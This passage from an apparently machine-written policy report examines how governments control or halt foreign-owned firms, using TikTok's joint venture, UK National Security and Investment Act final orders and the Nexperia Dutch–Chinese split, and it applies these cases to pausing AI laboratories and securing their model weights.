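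The Justice Department has a fair answer on ownership, since few people would say that a 19.9% shareholder owns a company. It has more trouble with the word "developed". If ByteDance's engineers wrote the app and the venture still uses their code, selling shares does not change who developed it. The code was also part of the security concern. In 2023 officials had asked for a new owner and for the code to leave China, but in 2026 the White House mentioned only the owner in its explanation.

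Experts interviewed for China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) said the reversal showed that the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the White House gave much the same reason for lifting the ban.

Members of Congress have had little chance to question the new company. Rozen's *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (2026) reported in July that Farrell would appear before a House committee on 15 September, but that did not happen. According to John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, TikTok withdrew on 27 August because it was facing lawsuits about child safety. Moolenaar said the meeting was to be about national security and not about children. The committee's list, House Select Committee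 on the CCP's *Hearings*, shows a hearing about import controls on 16 September and none about TikTok that month. TikTok is now due to attend a public round table on 15 December, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026).

The withdrawal may have been an ordinary legal precaution by the American company. But eight months after the sale, Moolenaar, who chairs the committee that oversees the matter, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether that company or ByteDance had made the decision.

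### If Beijing withdrew the licence

If China ordered ByteDance to cancel the licence and stop supplying code while Washington wanted TikTok to stay online, the order would bind ByteDance but, under American law, not the joint venture. ByteDance could not close the venture with 19.9% of the shares and one director's support. The servers and a working copy of the algorithm would be in Oracle's cloud. The venture would be in a better position than the subsidiary in the 2022 draft, which could have been forced offline for lack of a Chinese approval.

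The app would probably keep running at first. The venture might then need a court or Congress to protect it from a claim that it was using ByteDance's software without permission, and it would need engineers who could repair that software. In 2024 TikTok's witnesses said that ByteDance completely controlled the development of the source code, and that the American business relied on staff elsewhere in the group. TikTok told the D.C. Circuit that 270 days was too short to separate the two, and the government did not dispute this. Unless the venture has since built a team that understands the code, security flaws would accumulate and the app would slowly get worse. The new owners can refuse an order from Beijing, but the refusal would be worth more if they could also maintain the software.

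If Washington wanted the app offline and Beijing wanted it to continue, the machines and most of the managers would still be on American territory. Rozen notes that MGX is based in Abu Dhabi, so a third government might take an interest, but MGX could not keep Oracle's servers running by itself. Washington's difficulty would be legal, because the 2024 Act applies to apps that a foreign adversary controls, and the Justice Department has now accepted the sale as a reason to stop treating TikTok as banned on federal devices. Unless the unpublished terms of the deal include something like the temporary stop, officials would have to show that China had regained control or find another law that let them shut down a mostly American company.

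## British final orders under the National Security and Investment Act

A British minister can ring-fence a company without its agreement by writing the conditions into a final order under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021). The companies can object or propose their own terms beforehand, but the order takes effect whether or not they accept it, and disobeying it without a reasonable excuse is a crime. By contrast, the terms of TikTok's 2022 draft never bound ByteDance, because nobody signed them.

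Like the British government, CFIUS can impose conditions, but it usually uses agreements. The difference matters when circumstances change, because every party would have had to sign an amendment to TikTok's draft agreement, whereas the British minister can vary a final order alone. Agreements have an advantage abroad, since a company can promise to do something anywhere in the world, while a British order covers conduct outside the United Kingdom only for certain people and companies.

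### From a purchase to a final order

The process begins with a "trigger event", in which someone gains control of a business or an asset. A buyer gains control of a business when its holding of shares or votes rises above 25%, above 50%, or to at least 75%. It also gains control if it acquires enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution, or becomes able to influence the company's policy "materially", which requires no minimum shareholding. The business can be foreign, provided it operates in Britain or supplies customers there.

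Assets under the Act include source code, algorithms and any other information with economic value, which seems to cover model weights. Someone who acquires a right to use such an asset, or to direct its use, gains control of it. An American parent that licensed a new model to its British laboratory might therefore cause a trigger event without selling any shares.

In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, a buyer that crosses one of the share or voting thresholds must notify the government and wait for approval. Without approval, the purchase is void. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government plans to narrow the AI category to businesses that create or modify AI systems, which would exclude most businesses that only use them. The government also wants the data infrastructure category to cover third-party data centres and some cloud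 providers. An AI laboratory would still be covered, and the companies that house its machines might be added. These changes were not yet law in July 2026.

The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a minister in the Cabinet Office, makes the decisions. The minister can "call in" a deal for a full review if he or she reasonably suspects that it may create a risk to national security. After accepting a notification, the government has 30 working days to decide whether to call in the deal. If nobody notified the deal, the government has six months from when it becomes aware of the deal, and normally no more than five years from the deal itself. Google bought DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, in 2014, so the government can no longer call in that purchase.

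A full review lasts 30 working days, and the minister can add 45 more. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. Days spent waiting for information the government has demanded don't count. During the review, the minister can make an interim order to stop the companies from doing anything that would prejudice it. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, such an order could forbid the buyer to complete the deal or make the companies undo a merger already under way. A minister could use one to stop an American buyer from copying a British laboratory's model weights to its own servers. The interim order lapses when the minister clears the deal or a final order takes effect.

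The minister can make a final order only after concluding that the deal has probably created a risk to national security, or would create one. The minister must also reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate. Under section 26 of the Act, the order can require people "to do, or not to do, particular things". It can block a deal or unwind a finished one, as happened with a chip factory in Newport, Wales. It can also appoint someone to supervise the company's activities or conduct them, which could be useful in a crisis if a unit's managers refused to obey.

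Breaching an order carries up to five years in prison under Part 3 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The minister can fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Daily fines can reach the higher of £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover. An AI developer with worldwide sales of £20 billion could be fined up to £1 billion, plus £20 million a day. Directors and managers are personally liable if they consented to the breach or caused it by neglect. "Director" here includes anyone whose instructions the board habitually follows, which could mean an executive at the foreign parent.

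These penalties are largely untested. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) reports that no company has ever paid a penalty for failing to notify a deal, and that the government issued no penalties of any kind in the year to March 2026.

### Conduct outside the United Kingdom

A final order can cover anyone's conduct inside the United Kingdom. Under section 26(6), it can cover conduct elsewhere only if the person is:

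- a United Kingdom national;
- an individual who ordinarily lives in the United Kingdom;
- a company or other body formed under the law of any part of the United Kingdom; or
- carrying on business in the United Kingdom.

The last category matters most for a foreign parent. An American developer that sold its model directly to British customers would almost certainly be carrying on business in the UK, but a holding company that only owned shares in a British laboratory could argue that only the laboratory did so. Notices of final orders often name the foreign parent anyway. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Advanced Manufacturing (Sheffield) Limited by Walsin Lihwa Europe S.à r.l* (2025), for instance, lists the Taiwanese parent alongside its Luxembourg subsidiary and the British engineering firm.

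If an order covered a laboratory's engineers, a British citizen working in San Francisco would have to obey it, but an American colleague in the same office generally would not.

Ministers can demand information from more people abroad than they can bind with a final order. Section 21 lets them question any foreign buyer of a British company, even one that does no other business in Britain. Section 26(6), which limits what final orders can require abroad, has no equivalent category for such buyers. A minister might therefore be able to make a foreign parent reveal where it keeps copies of a model, but not make it delete those held abroad.

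Section 52 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* allows prosecutors to bring a case in Britain for a breach committed anywhere, whatever the offender's nationality. This does not widen the duty, because a person can breach only a requirement that applied to them. It would also be hard to collect a fine from a company with no money or staff in Britain.

A foreign parent might have a defence even if the order applied to it. Section 33 does not define a "reasonable excuse", and a parent whose own government had ordered the opposite would surely cite that order as its excuse, as Dresser did in 1982. TikTok's draft made the companies give up such defences in advance, but under a final order a British court would have to decide whether the excuse was reasonable.

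### Nine orders in a year, none on an AI developer

In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications, up from 1,143 the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). It called in 60 deals, six of which nobody had notified. It made nine final orders, down from 17. One blocked a deal and eight attached conditions. Ministers also varied three older orders and revoked two.

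Five of the nine orders involved buyers linked to Britain, three to China and two to the United States. A buyer can have links to more than one country. When a notified deal ended in a final order, the median time from notification to order was 122 working days, or nearly six months. Starting this process from the beginning would take too long for a government that needed to stop a dangerous model within a week.

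AI was not among the sectors linked to the nine orders. The government's list, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, includes no AI developer for 2025 or for 2026 up to April. The later orders in May and July were not about AI companies either. One was the UK Government's *Acquisition of Balmoral Comtec Limited by Freudenberg Flow Technologies Limited* (2026), and the other was a second order on the chip designer FTDI. The government called in deals in every sensitive sector except synthetic biology, so it did examine at least one deal connected with AI.

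The closest precedents for an AI laboratory are therefore orders on other advanced technologies. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) criticises the annual report for not explaining which conditions the government imposed or why, so the notices of individual orders are better evidence.

### What the notices require

Four notices show the range of conditions. The UK Government's *Publication of Notice of Final Order* (2022) concerned Sichuan Development Holding's investment in Ligeance Aerospace Technology, both Chinese companies. Britain could intervene because Ligeance owned Gardner Aerospace, a British aerospace business. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Ultra PMES Limited by ESCO Maritime Solutions Limited* (2025) allowed an American group to buy a supplier of naval equipment.

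The other two orders protect a technology and a service. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) cleared an American company's purchase of a British quantum computing firm. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026) dealt with a telephone and internet company that also serves British government departments.

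| Company | Limits on the owner | What the government can see | Continuity duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner Aerospace (Ligeance order, October 2022) | Representatives of both Chinese companies leave the board of Gardner's holding company; the British companies restrict the information they share with them | A government observer sits on the board; the British companies report transfers of assets to the owners | None published |
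| Ultra (February 2025) | Board members need security clearance; the companies must sell their British defence capabilities if the minister requires it "under certain circumstances" | A government non-executive director, a chief security officer and a security sub-committee | Work on certain British defence contracts stays in the United Kingdom |
| Oxford Ionics (September 2025) | None published | The government can have the hardware independently tested as part of its programmes or contracts | Current and future hardware, qualified staff, assets and manufacturing capacity stay in the United Kingdom |
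| Manx Telecom (April 2026) | A cyber security group inside the company does the work that affects national security, overseen by a senior executive | None published | The company keeps providing certain services to the government while it has a contract to do so |

The limits on owners are milder than those at Leonardo DRS. The Ligeance notice removes the owners' representatives from a board but does not transfer the owners' votes. Unless the full order is stricter, Ligeance could still dismiss directors who resisted it, as long as it did not replace them with its own representatives. At Manx Telecom, the security group separates sensitive work from the rest of the business, but the notice does not bar the owner from choosing who runs the group.

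An observer can warn the government about a planned closure but normally cannot vote. Ultra's government director presumably can, but one vote probably would not be enough to defeat the rest of the board. Even an observer may put buyers off. Shoosmiths' *Government appoints observer to Board as provision for NSI clearance* suggests that buyers might start to demand a clause letting them abandon a purchase if the government insisted on an observer.

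Most of the continuity duties concern location. Oxford Ionics must keep people and machines in Britain, but the published conditions don't require it to run the machines. An AI laboratory under the same terms could switch off its model for a month without clearly breaching them, provided it kept its engineers and equipment in Britain. The American golden share at US Steel is stricter because it restricts idling as well as relocation. A second quantum company, Oxford Nanoscience, received similar conditions in December 2025. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes the aim for both quantum companies as supporting government programmes and ensuring continuity of supply.

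Manx Telecom has a duty to provide a service. A similar duty on an AI laboratory would protect hospitals that used its model much better than a rule about where the machines were, but Manx Telecom's duty lasts only as long as the contract. It also applies to "certain services provided to the UK Government", so a version for an AI laboratory might leave private customers unprotected.

Under section 30, the government can, if the Treasury agrees, lend to a company or otherwise support it financially as a result of a final order. Ministers could use this to keep a laboratory open after its parent stopped funding it. In TikTok's draft, by contrast, a lack of funding from ByteDance was a reason to take the app offline.

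### Whether a minister could add a power to halt

None of these four notices lets the government stop the company's operations on demand. The closest condition in a recent order applies to Fireblitz, a British smoke alarm supplier that a Chinese-owned company took over in 2024. Clifford Chance's *Ain't no place like home* reports that Fireblitz may not develop, make or market its own internet-connected devices. A similar order could ban an AI laboratory from training models above a certain size. But this would be a standing ban on one activity, and officials could not use it to stop something the order had allowed.

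A final order could contain a halt power without the public knowing, because the notices are summaries and the minister can leave out anything that would harm national security or a company's commercial interests. The Act would allow such a power. Ultra's order already lets the minister force a sale later, and a similar clause could require a laboratory to pause a model within an hour of an instruction.

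If the original order had no such clause, the minister could try to add one by varying the order. Section 27 sets no timetable and no separate test for this, so a variation could be much faster than a new order. The Act requires the minister to consider the companies' arguments before making a final order but does not expressly require this for variations. A court might still expect a fair hearing. Variations so far seem to have been modest. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Ligeance Aerospace Technology Co. Ltd* (2024) kept all the earlier conditions, clarified some of the security requirements and added unnamed "additional respondents" to the parties who must obey it.

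The main legal obstacle is that a final order must address a risk that arises from the acquisition, and presumably a variation must too. As with CFIUS, that would make it hard to justify halting a model that was dangerous because of a mistake in its training. The minister would have a better case if the foreign parent had supplied the model or was refusing to repair it.

The minister also needs an existing order to vary. The government clears more than 95% of notified deals without calling them in, and it can call in each trigger event only once. If a laboratory's purchase went through without conditions, the government could not use these powers over it until control changed again, unless the companies had given false information. Licensing a new model might give the minister another opportunity, but only if it counted as a trigger event and created a risk of its own.

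### How closely the courts look

A company that received a halt order could ask for judicial review, normally within 28 days. The best guide to its chances is the High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). FTDI, founded in Glasgow and now managed from Singapore, designs chips for USB connections. FTDI Holding, a British company owned by Chinese investment funds, bought 80.2% of FTDI in December 2021. The funds' general partner is JAC Capital, a private equity company backed by the Chinese state. In November 2024 the minister ordered FTDI Holding to sell its entire stake, because the holding company's owners could use FTDI to disrupt critical national infrastructure that relied on FTDI's products.

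FTDI Holding argued that the order interfered disproportionately with its property and that the safeguards it had offered would have been enough. The two judges assessed proportionality for themselves rather than only asking whether the minister had been irrational. But they gave the minister's view so much weight that, in the words of an earlier judgment they cited, the difference was "in practice small". They accepted that conditions and monitoring would have reduced the risk, but upheld the order to sell because the minister had concluded that nothing else would reduce the risk as much.

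The court also interpreted the deadline in the government's favour. In 2022 an official looked at company records that showed FTDI Holding's purchase, but she was investigating a different deal and did not realise that this one might matter. The judges held that the government had not become "aware" of the purchase then, so the six-month period for calling it in had not begun.

FTDI Holding won on one point, that the order did not adequately state its reasons, as the Act requires. The judges found the relevant paragraphs "largely formulaic, uninformative". Officials had advised that only the risk to infrastructure justified a sale, yet the order also cited the transfer of technology to China. The judges still left the order in force because the minister had sufficient reasons when he signed it.

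FTDI Holding and its lawyers could not see some of the evidence, which special advocates addressed before the judges in closed sessions. A laboratory challenging a halt order could face the same difficulty. It might also have to stay shut while it waited for a ruling, as the High Court refused in January 2025 to give FTDI Holding temporary relief from the order to sell. The judges' deference to the government would also help a minister who had ordered a laboratory to keep running. However, the judges were reviewing a remedy for a risky acquisition, so the case does not settle whether a minister could use the Act against a danger unrelated to ownership.

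The sale was slow even after the UK Government won in court. It approved a buyer, Willow Vision, under an order that took effect on 1 July 2026, almost 20 months after the original one (*Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited*, 2026). The new order restricts payments, communications between the parties and FTDI's activities, because FTDI's past ownership could still pose a risk to infrastructure. An AI laboratory's former parent could pose a similar risk if it kept a copy of the model or knew the model's weaknesses.

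### Opposite orders to a naval supplier

Suppose the US government ordered ESCO Technologies, the American parent in the Ultra case, to stop work for the Royal Navy, and the British government wanted the work to continue. American law would bind the parent, but so would the British order, which names it. ESCO Maritime Solutions, the British subsidiary, must do the protected work in the United Kingdom. If its managers closed the workshop on instructions from America, British prosecutors could charge them.

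The British government could probably keep the workshop open for a while. Its director would likely hear of a planned closure early, and the minister could vary the order to appoint someone to run the business. The forced sale would take longer unless a buyer was ready.

Washington might still be able to cut off American parts and designs. Ultra's order requires a government-approved plan for handling the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. British officials evidently expected those rules to affect the company, but an internal plan cannot replace an export licence if Washington refuses to grant one.

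If the British government wanted work to stop and the US government wanted it to continue, Britain could cancel its own purchase orders. Stopping ESCO's work for other navies would be harder. The minister would need to vary the final order or find another law, and ESCO might move that work to the United States, since the published duty to stay in Britain covers only British defence programmes. Moving a production line could take months, but an American AI developer that already held its British laboratory's model weights could restart the model in the United States the same day.

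## Nexperia: Dutch and Chinese orders to one chip company

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, had no mitigation agreement with the Dutch government when a Dutch minister took power over its decisions in September 2025. Four days later, the Chinese government restricted exports from Nexperia's factories in China. Nobody had decided in advance which part of the company would answer to which government, and by late 2026 the company had split into two businesses, one run from Nijmegen and one from China.

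Wingtech Technology, a Chinese electronics company, paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. The Netherlands was the host state for Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen, and China was the home state. Nexperia in turn owned subsidiaries in China. China was the host state for its factory in Dongguan, in the south of the country, although the factory's immediate owner was Dutch.

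### A production chain across two continents

Nexperia ships more than 110 billion products a year. Most are simple, cheap chips, which cars need for headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026).

Nexperia produces most of its silicon wafers, the thin discs that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. It then ships the wafers to factories in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from Dongguan, China, the head of the Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The European factories therefore depended on China to finish most of their chips, and Dongguan depended on Europe for wafers.

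### The minister's order of 30 September

From late 2023 Nexperia held voluntary talks with the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs about security concerns. By 2025 the American government had blacklisted Wingtech. It was about to extend its trade restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a blacklisted one, under a rule described by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

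The minister, Vincent Karremans, gave different reasons for acting. In a letter to parliament of 14 October (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he wrote that Zhang had improperly moved production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside the Nexperia group. He also wrote that he had not taken instructions from any other country or consulted one before acting. A second letter with the same title, dated 19 November 2025, adds that there were plans to close or greatly reduce the European factories and research sites once enough had been moved. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that Zhang denies the allegations.

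Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, which lets ministers secure supplies of important goods. The Act dates from 1952, and the government describes this as its first use since then. Unlike the laws behind CFIUS and British final orders, the Act does not tie the government's power to an acquisition, so Karremans did not have to show that the risk came from Wingtech's purchase of Nexperia. He also did not need the company's consent.

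For up to a year, Karremans's order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity. According to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*, the order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel. Karremans objected to reports that the Netherlands had taken control, describing the state as a supervisor that could stop harmful decisions while ordinary business went on.

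More important for halt orders, Karremans wrote in the November letter that he had designed the order so that normal production at every Nexperia factory in the world, and all of the company's exports, could continue and even had to. By his account, the order therefore required the Dongguan factory to keep producing and exporting as normal.

### What the Enterprise Chamber did

On 1 October, the day after the order, several Nexperia directors accused Zhang of mismanagement before the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes over how companies are run. The Dutch state and Nexperia's works council, which represents its employees, joined the case as interested parties.

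The chamber suspended Zhang as a director, appointed a temporary non-executive director with a casting vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Wingtech later appealed, complaining that the court had made its first decisions "in a single day", according to Just Auto. A further ruling on 7 October kept the restrictions in place.

These measures resemble an American proxy agreement, but a court imposed them without the owner's consent. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares and has lost only its majority of the votes. It keeps control of one share so that it can attend shareholders' meetings and see company information. The proxy holders at Leonardo DRS must put the American national interest first, whereas the people the chamber appointed are supposed to run Nexperia in the interests of the two Dutch companies at the top of the group.

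The measures worked at once in Nijmegen. Dutch law governs those two companies, and the managers who had brought the case took over from Zhang. Unlike in China, Wingtech had no second set of managers in Nijmegen who could carry on as before.

The Dutch government says that the court case and the minister's order were completely separate, and the chamber says the order played no role in its February 2026 decision to open an investigation. That may be right legally, but the two were close in substance. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the chamber doubted Zhang's management partly because there were signs that Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry. The company seems to have broken whatever promises it made in the voluntary talks as soon as it faced the threat of American sanctions.

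### China's export ban

On 4 October the Chinese government imposed an export control aimed specifically at Nexperia. The company's Chinese factories could no longer deliver to customers abroad without a licence.

The Dutch minister now required the Dongguan plant to keep exporting, while the Chinese government forbade exports without its permission. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries obeyed Beijing. Their managers and workers were in China, and chips could leave the country only through Chinese customs, so a manager who preferred the Dutch order could not have carried it out.

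Licences were slow and uncertain, so customers soon ran short of chips and some companies had to stop production. Carmakers looked for other suppliers. Nexperia's factories in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering because the Chinese measure did not cover them, but all sites outside Dongguan had together accounted for only about 30% of shipments, so China could stop most of the company's output without any authority over Nijmegen.

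### Seals, bank accounts and wages

The dispute then spread to the management of the Chinese subsidiaries. On 18 October Nexperia China published a letter telling employees that it was an independent Chinese company and that they should follow its instructions. The letter said they had "the right to reject" instructions from outside, according to a translation in China Economic Review's *Nexperia China tells employees to ignore orders from Dutch head office*.

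Nexperia B.V., the Dutch operating company, owned 100% of its main Chinese subsidiary and, as its shareholder, would normally decide who ran it. But it had to exercise that right in China, through people and documents that the local managers controlled.

Company seals were one obstacle. A Chinese company stamps its seal on contracts, bank forms and official filings, much as companies elsewhere use an authorised signature. Whoever holds the seal can usually act for the company, and an owner without it may struggle even to register a new manager. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters accused the Chinese entities of misappropriating their seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. It also said they had refused to pay for wafers and had sent false information to customers and suppliers.

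This is one party's account of a bitter quarrel, and Wingtech says it has done nothing that would disrupt the business. But nobody disputes that the Chinese unit declared it would follow only its own management, and the Enterprise Chamber found a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia.

Control of the bank accounts probably determined whom the employees obeyed. On 19 October headquarters said that Chinese staff still received their normal pay and could still use company systems, according to a Reuters report that Digitimes summarised. Nexperia China promised that wages and benefits would stay stable. If customers paid the Chinese unit directly, it could meet its payroll without money from Nijmegen, and a threat from headquarters to stop wages would have pushed staff further towards local management. An employee in Dongguan who followed Dutch instructions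 would have risked a dispute with local managers, whose side the Chinese government had taken.

### The wafers

Headquarters still controlled the wafers that the Dongguan factory needed, and on 26 October it suspended supplies. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, told customers that the suspension was "a direct consequence" of local management's failure to keep to the payment terms, according to a letter that Reuters saw and Malay Mail (2025) reported.

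In November headquarters said it had not stopped shipping wafers altogether. It was selling some directly to customers, who would have to find someone to package the chips. It also estimated that the Chinese unit had enough wafers and finished products for several months. Nexperia China also told customers it had enough stock, and said it had found new wafer suppliers, according to CCPIT's *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds* (2025). Both sides had reasons to say supplies were sufficient, since headquarters wanted to avoid blame for the shortage and the Chinese unit wanted to keep its customers. But if they were right, the suspension could not have quickly forced Dongguan to submit.

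The wafer cutoff did hurt over a longer period. The Chinese unit worked with Chinese manufacturers to develop 12-inch replacement wafers, larger than the eight-inch type. In August 2026, its management announced that it had reached mass production less than 11 months after the cutoff, as Zhang Jie (2026) reports in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* for China Daily. A month later, Yicai more cautiously described "risk production", an early stage before full volume, and reported that Dongguan's output was still recovering gradually. The unit expected its three main product lines to have entirely Chinese supply chains by the end of 2026. Industry insiders told Yicai that competitors had probably taken some of its market share in the meantime.

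Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen has also been rebuilding, by adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. The company's 2025 revenue fell only about 1%, to $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). But it recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for the year, and it removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts from 1 October 2025 because it no longer had actual control of them, although it still held legal title.

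Stopping supplies turned out to be much easier than forcing them to continue. China stopped exports from its territory, and Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen stopped wafers leaving the factories it controlled, but neither could make the other supply what it needed. A golden share like the one at US Steel would have had the same limitation in Dongguan, since a Dutch veto over idling the factory would not have got its chips through Chinese customs.

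### Why the Netherlands suspended its order

A deal between the United States and China, announced on 1 November, eased the deadlock. It set out arrangements for resuming exports of Nexperia's chips, under which companies could apply for exemptions from the Chinese control. Washington also withdrew the measure that had threatened Nexperia. By the end of 2025, the Dutch, Chinese and American governments had all retracted their measures affecting the company, as Sterling and Meijer note in a Reuters report.

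Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He wrote that China appeared to be granting licences to European and other customers, and that a suspension would help the talks on a lasting solution. He called the suspension "a constructive step" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of production equipment and knowledge between its sites.

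China's control over the finished chips clearly gave it leverage, but Karremans gave up less than it seems, because he could bargain away only his own order. The Enterprise Chamber's measures stayed in force, so Zhang remained suspended and Wingtech still could not vote its shares. Karremans wrote that these measures strengthened his confidence, and that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the behaviour that had prompted his order.

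That also meant the diplomatic settlement could not end the dispute. Chip supplies partly resumed, but the company stayed divided. In February 2026 the chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place, saying that Nexperia needed calm and a management unhampered by the quarrel between its divisions.

### Opposite orders from the courts

In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a court in Dongguan, China, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over the company. Nexperia later sued Wingtech, Nexperia China and Zhang in the Netherlands for damages it puts at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

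Courts in both countries then issued orders that took effect before any trial. The table draws on Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the newspaper 每日经济新闻's *ST闻泰：荷兰法院驳回NexperiaB.V.关于商标侵权临时禁令的请求* (2026), and Nexperia (2026), a company statement of 31 August.

| Court | Order | Response or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dongguan, August 2026 | Froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia B.V. and its sister company ITEC, along with their stakes in Chinese subsidiaries | Nexperia says the freeze does not affect its daily operations |
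| Dongguan, 2 November 2026 | Issued a preservation order that Wingtech could use to oppose sales of Nexperia's intellectual property or assets | The Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from using it that way |
| Enterprise Chamber, 11 November 2026 | Told Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business | Wingtech says the ruling has no effect in China and that it will appeal |
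| District court in The Hague, November 2026 | Barred Nexperia China from relying on a Jiangsu court's ruling inside the European Union | The court refused Nexperia's request for a trademark injunction, and the ruling leaves rights in China untouched |

The Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw two claims. In one, Wingtech demanded that the chamber's investigation stop. In the other, it demanded all the shares in Nexperia B.V., free of charge, if the investigation went on. The chamber called Wingtech's conduct an "abuse of law" and backed most of its new orders with fines of €5 million for each violation or each day, up to €300 million in total.

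Wingtech replied that a Dutch court had no right to tell it what to argue in China. It also warned that anyone who helped violate the Chinese preservation orders could face liability under Chinese law, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A buyer of Nexperia's patents could therefore break the law in Dongguan even if the purchase was lawful in Amsterdam.

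Each court's leverage depends largely on the property it can reach. Wingtech has a great deal to lose in the Netherlands, where a court-appointed administrator already holds its Nexperia shares. Nexperia B.V. has much less left to lose in China, where the Dongguan court froze its stakes in subsidiaries it had already stopped controlling. The freeze would still complicate any attempt by Nexperia B.V. to sell those companies or regain control of them.

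The stalemate has hurt Wingtech financially. Its revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and it made a net loss of 623 million yuan after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. But the court-appointed officials say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls and other policies in several large countries. Governments that have given Nexperia no orders therefore also influence who can safely own it.

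### Selling the factory instead

Wingtech says the officials have proposed a formal separation they called "Two Circles". Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest, leaving Wingtech with a minority stake. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials say they are not currently trying to divide the company or preparing to sell a majority stake, though the chamber has allowed them to ask investors whether they would want one.

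Britain had already used its investment law to order Nexperia to sell most of a factory. The order, made in November 2022, covered at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip plant in south Wales that Nexperia had fully owned since July 2021. Vishay, an American chip company, agreed to buy the plant for $177 million in November 2023 and completed the purchase in March 2024.

Once Vishay owned Newport, no Chinese parent could tell its managers to close the plant or move its equipment, so Britain did not need a ring fence or board observers to watch for such instructions. But the sale came about 16 months after the order. This solution also depended on the whole plant being in Britain. A Dutch order to sell Nexperia could have replaced the owner in Nijmegen but left Dongguan under Chinese law and with the same managers.

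### How far an AI company would be different

Nexperia's two halves could hurt each other because Dongguan had no wafers of its own, and Hamburg and Manchester had too few places to send theirs. Each half needed many months to replace the stage of production it lacked, which gave the governments time and a reason to negotiate. An AI laboratory with a full copy of the model weights might have every stage it needs. Losing its parent's later models and security fixes would hurt it more slowly than China's export ban hurt Nexperia.

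The same difference would make one state's halt order less effective. China could stop most of Nexperia's deliveries by controlling one factory, whereas a government that closed one AI site would stop only the service running there. Export licensing also suited chips because customs officers can hold physical shipments. A model's answers travel over a network, so officials would have to make the operator block foreign users or cut the connection.

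The Goods Availability Act, which dates from 1952, might not cover an AI model. A minister would have to persuade a court that a running model, or access to it, counts as a good under the Act, which would be easier to argue for servers and chips.

The struggle inside the Chinese subsidiaries applies more directly to AI. An AI laboratory abroad also has a bank account, a payroll and a local manager who can sign for it, and its administrator passwords could matter as much as the seals did in China. If the laboratory's managers changed the passwords and its customers began paying into a new account, the parent could lose control of the business while still owning all the shares, and have to write to customers about it as Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen did.

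## Foreign units of American cloud and AI companies in Europe and the Gulf

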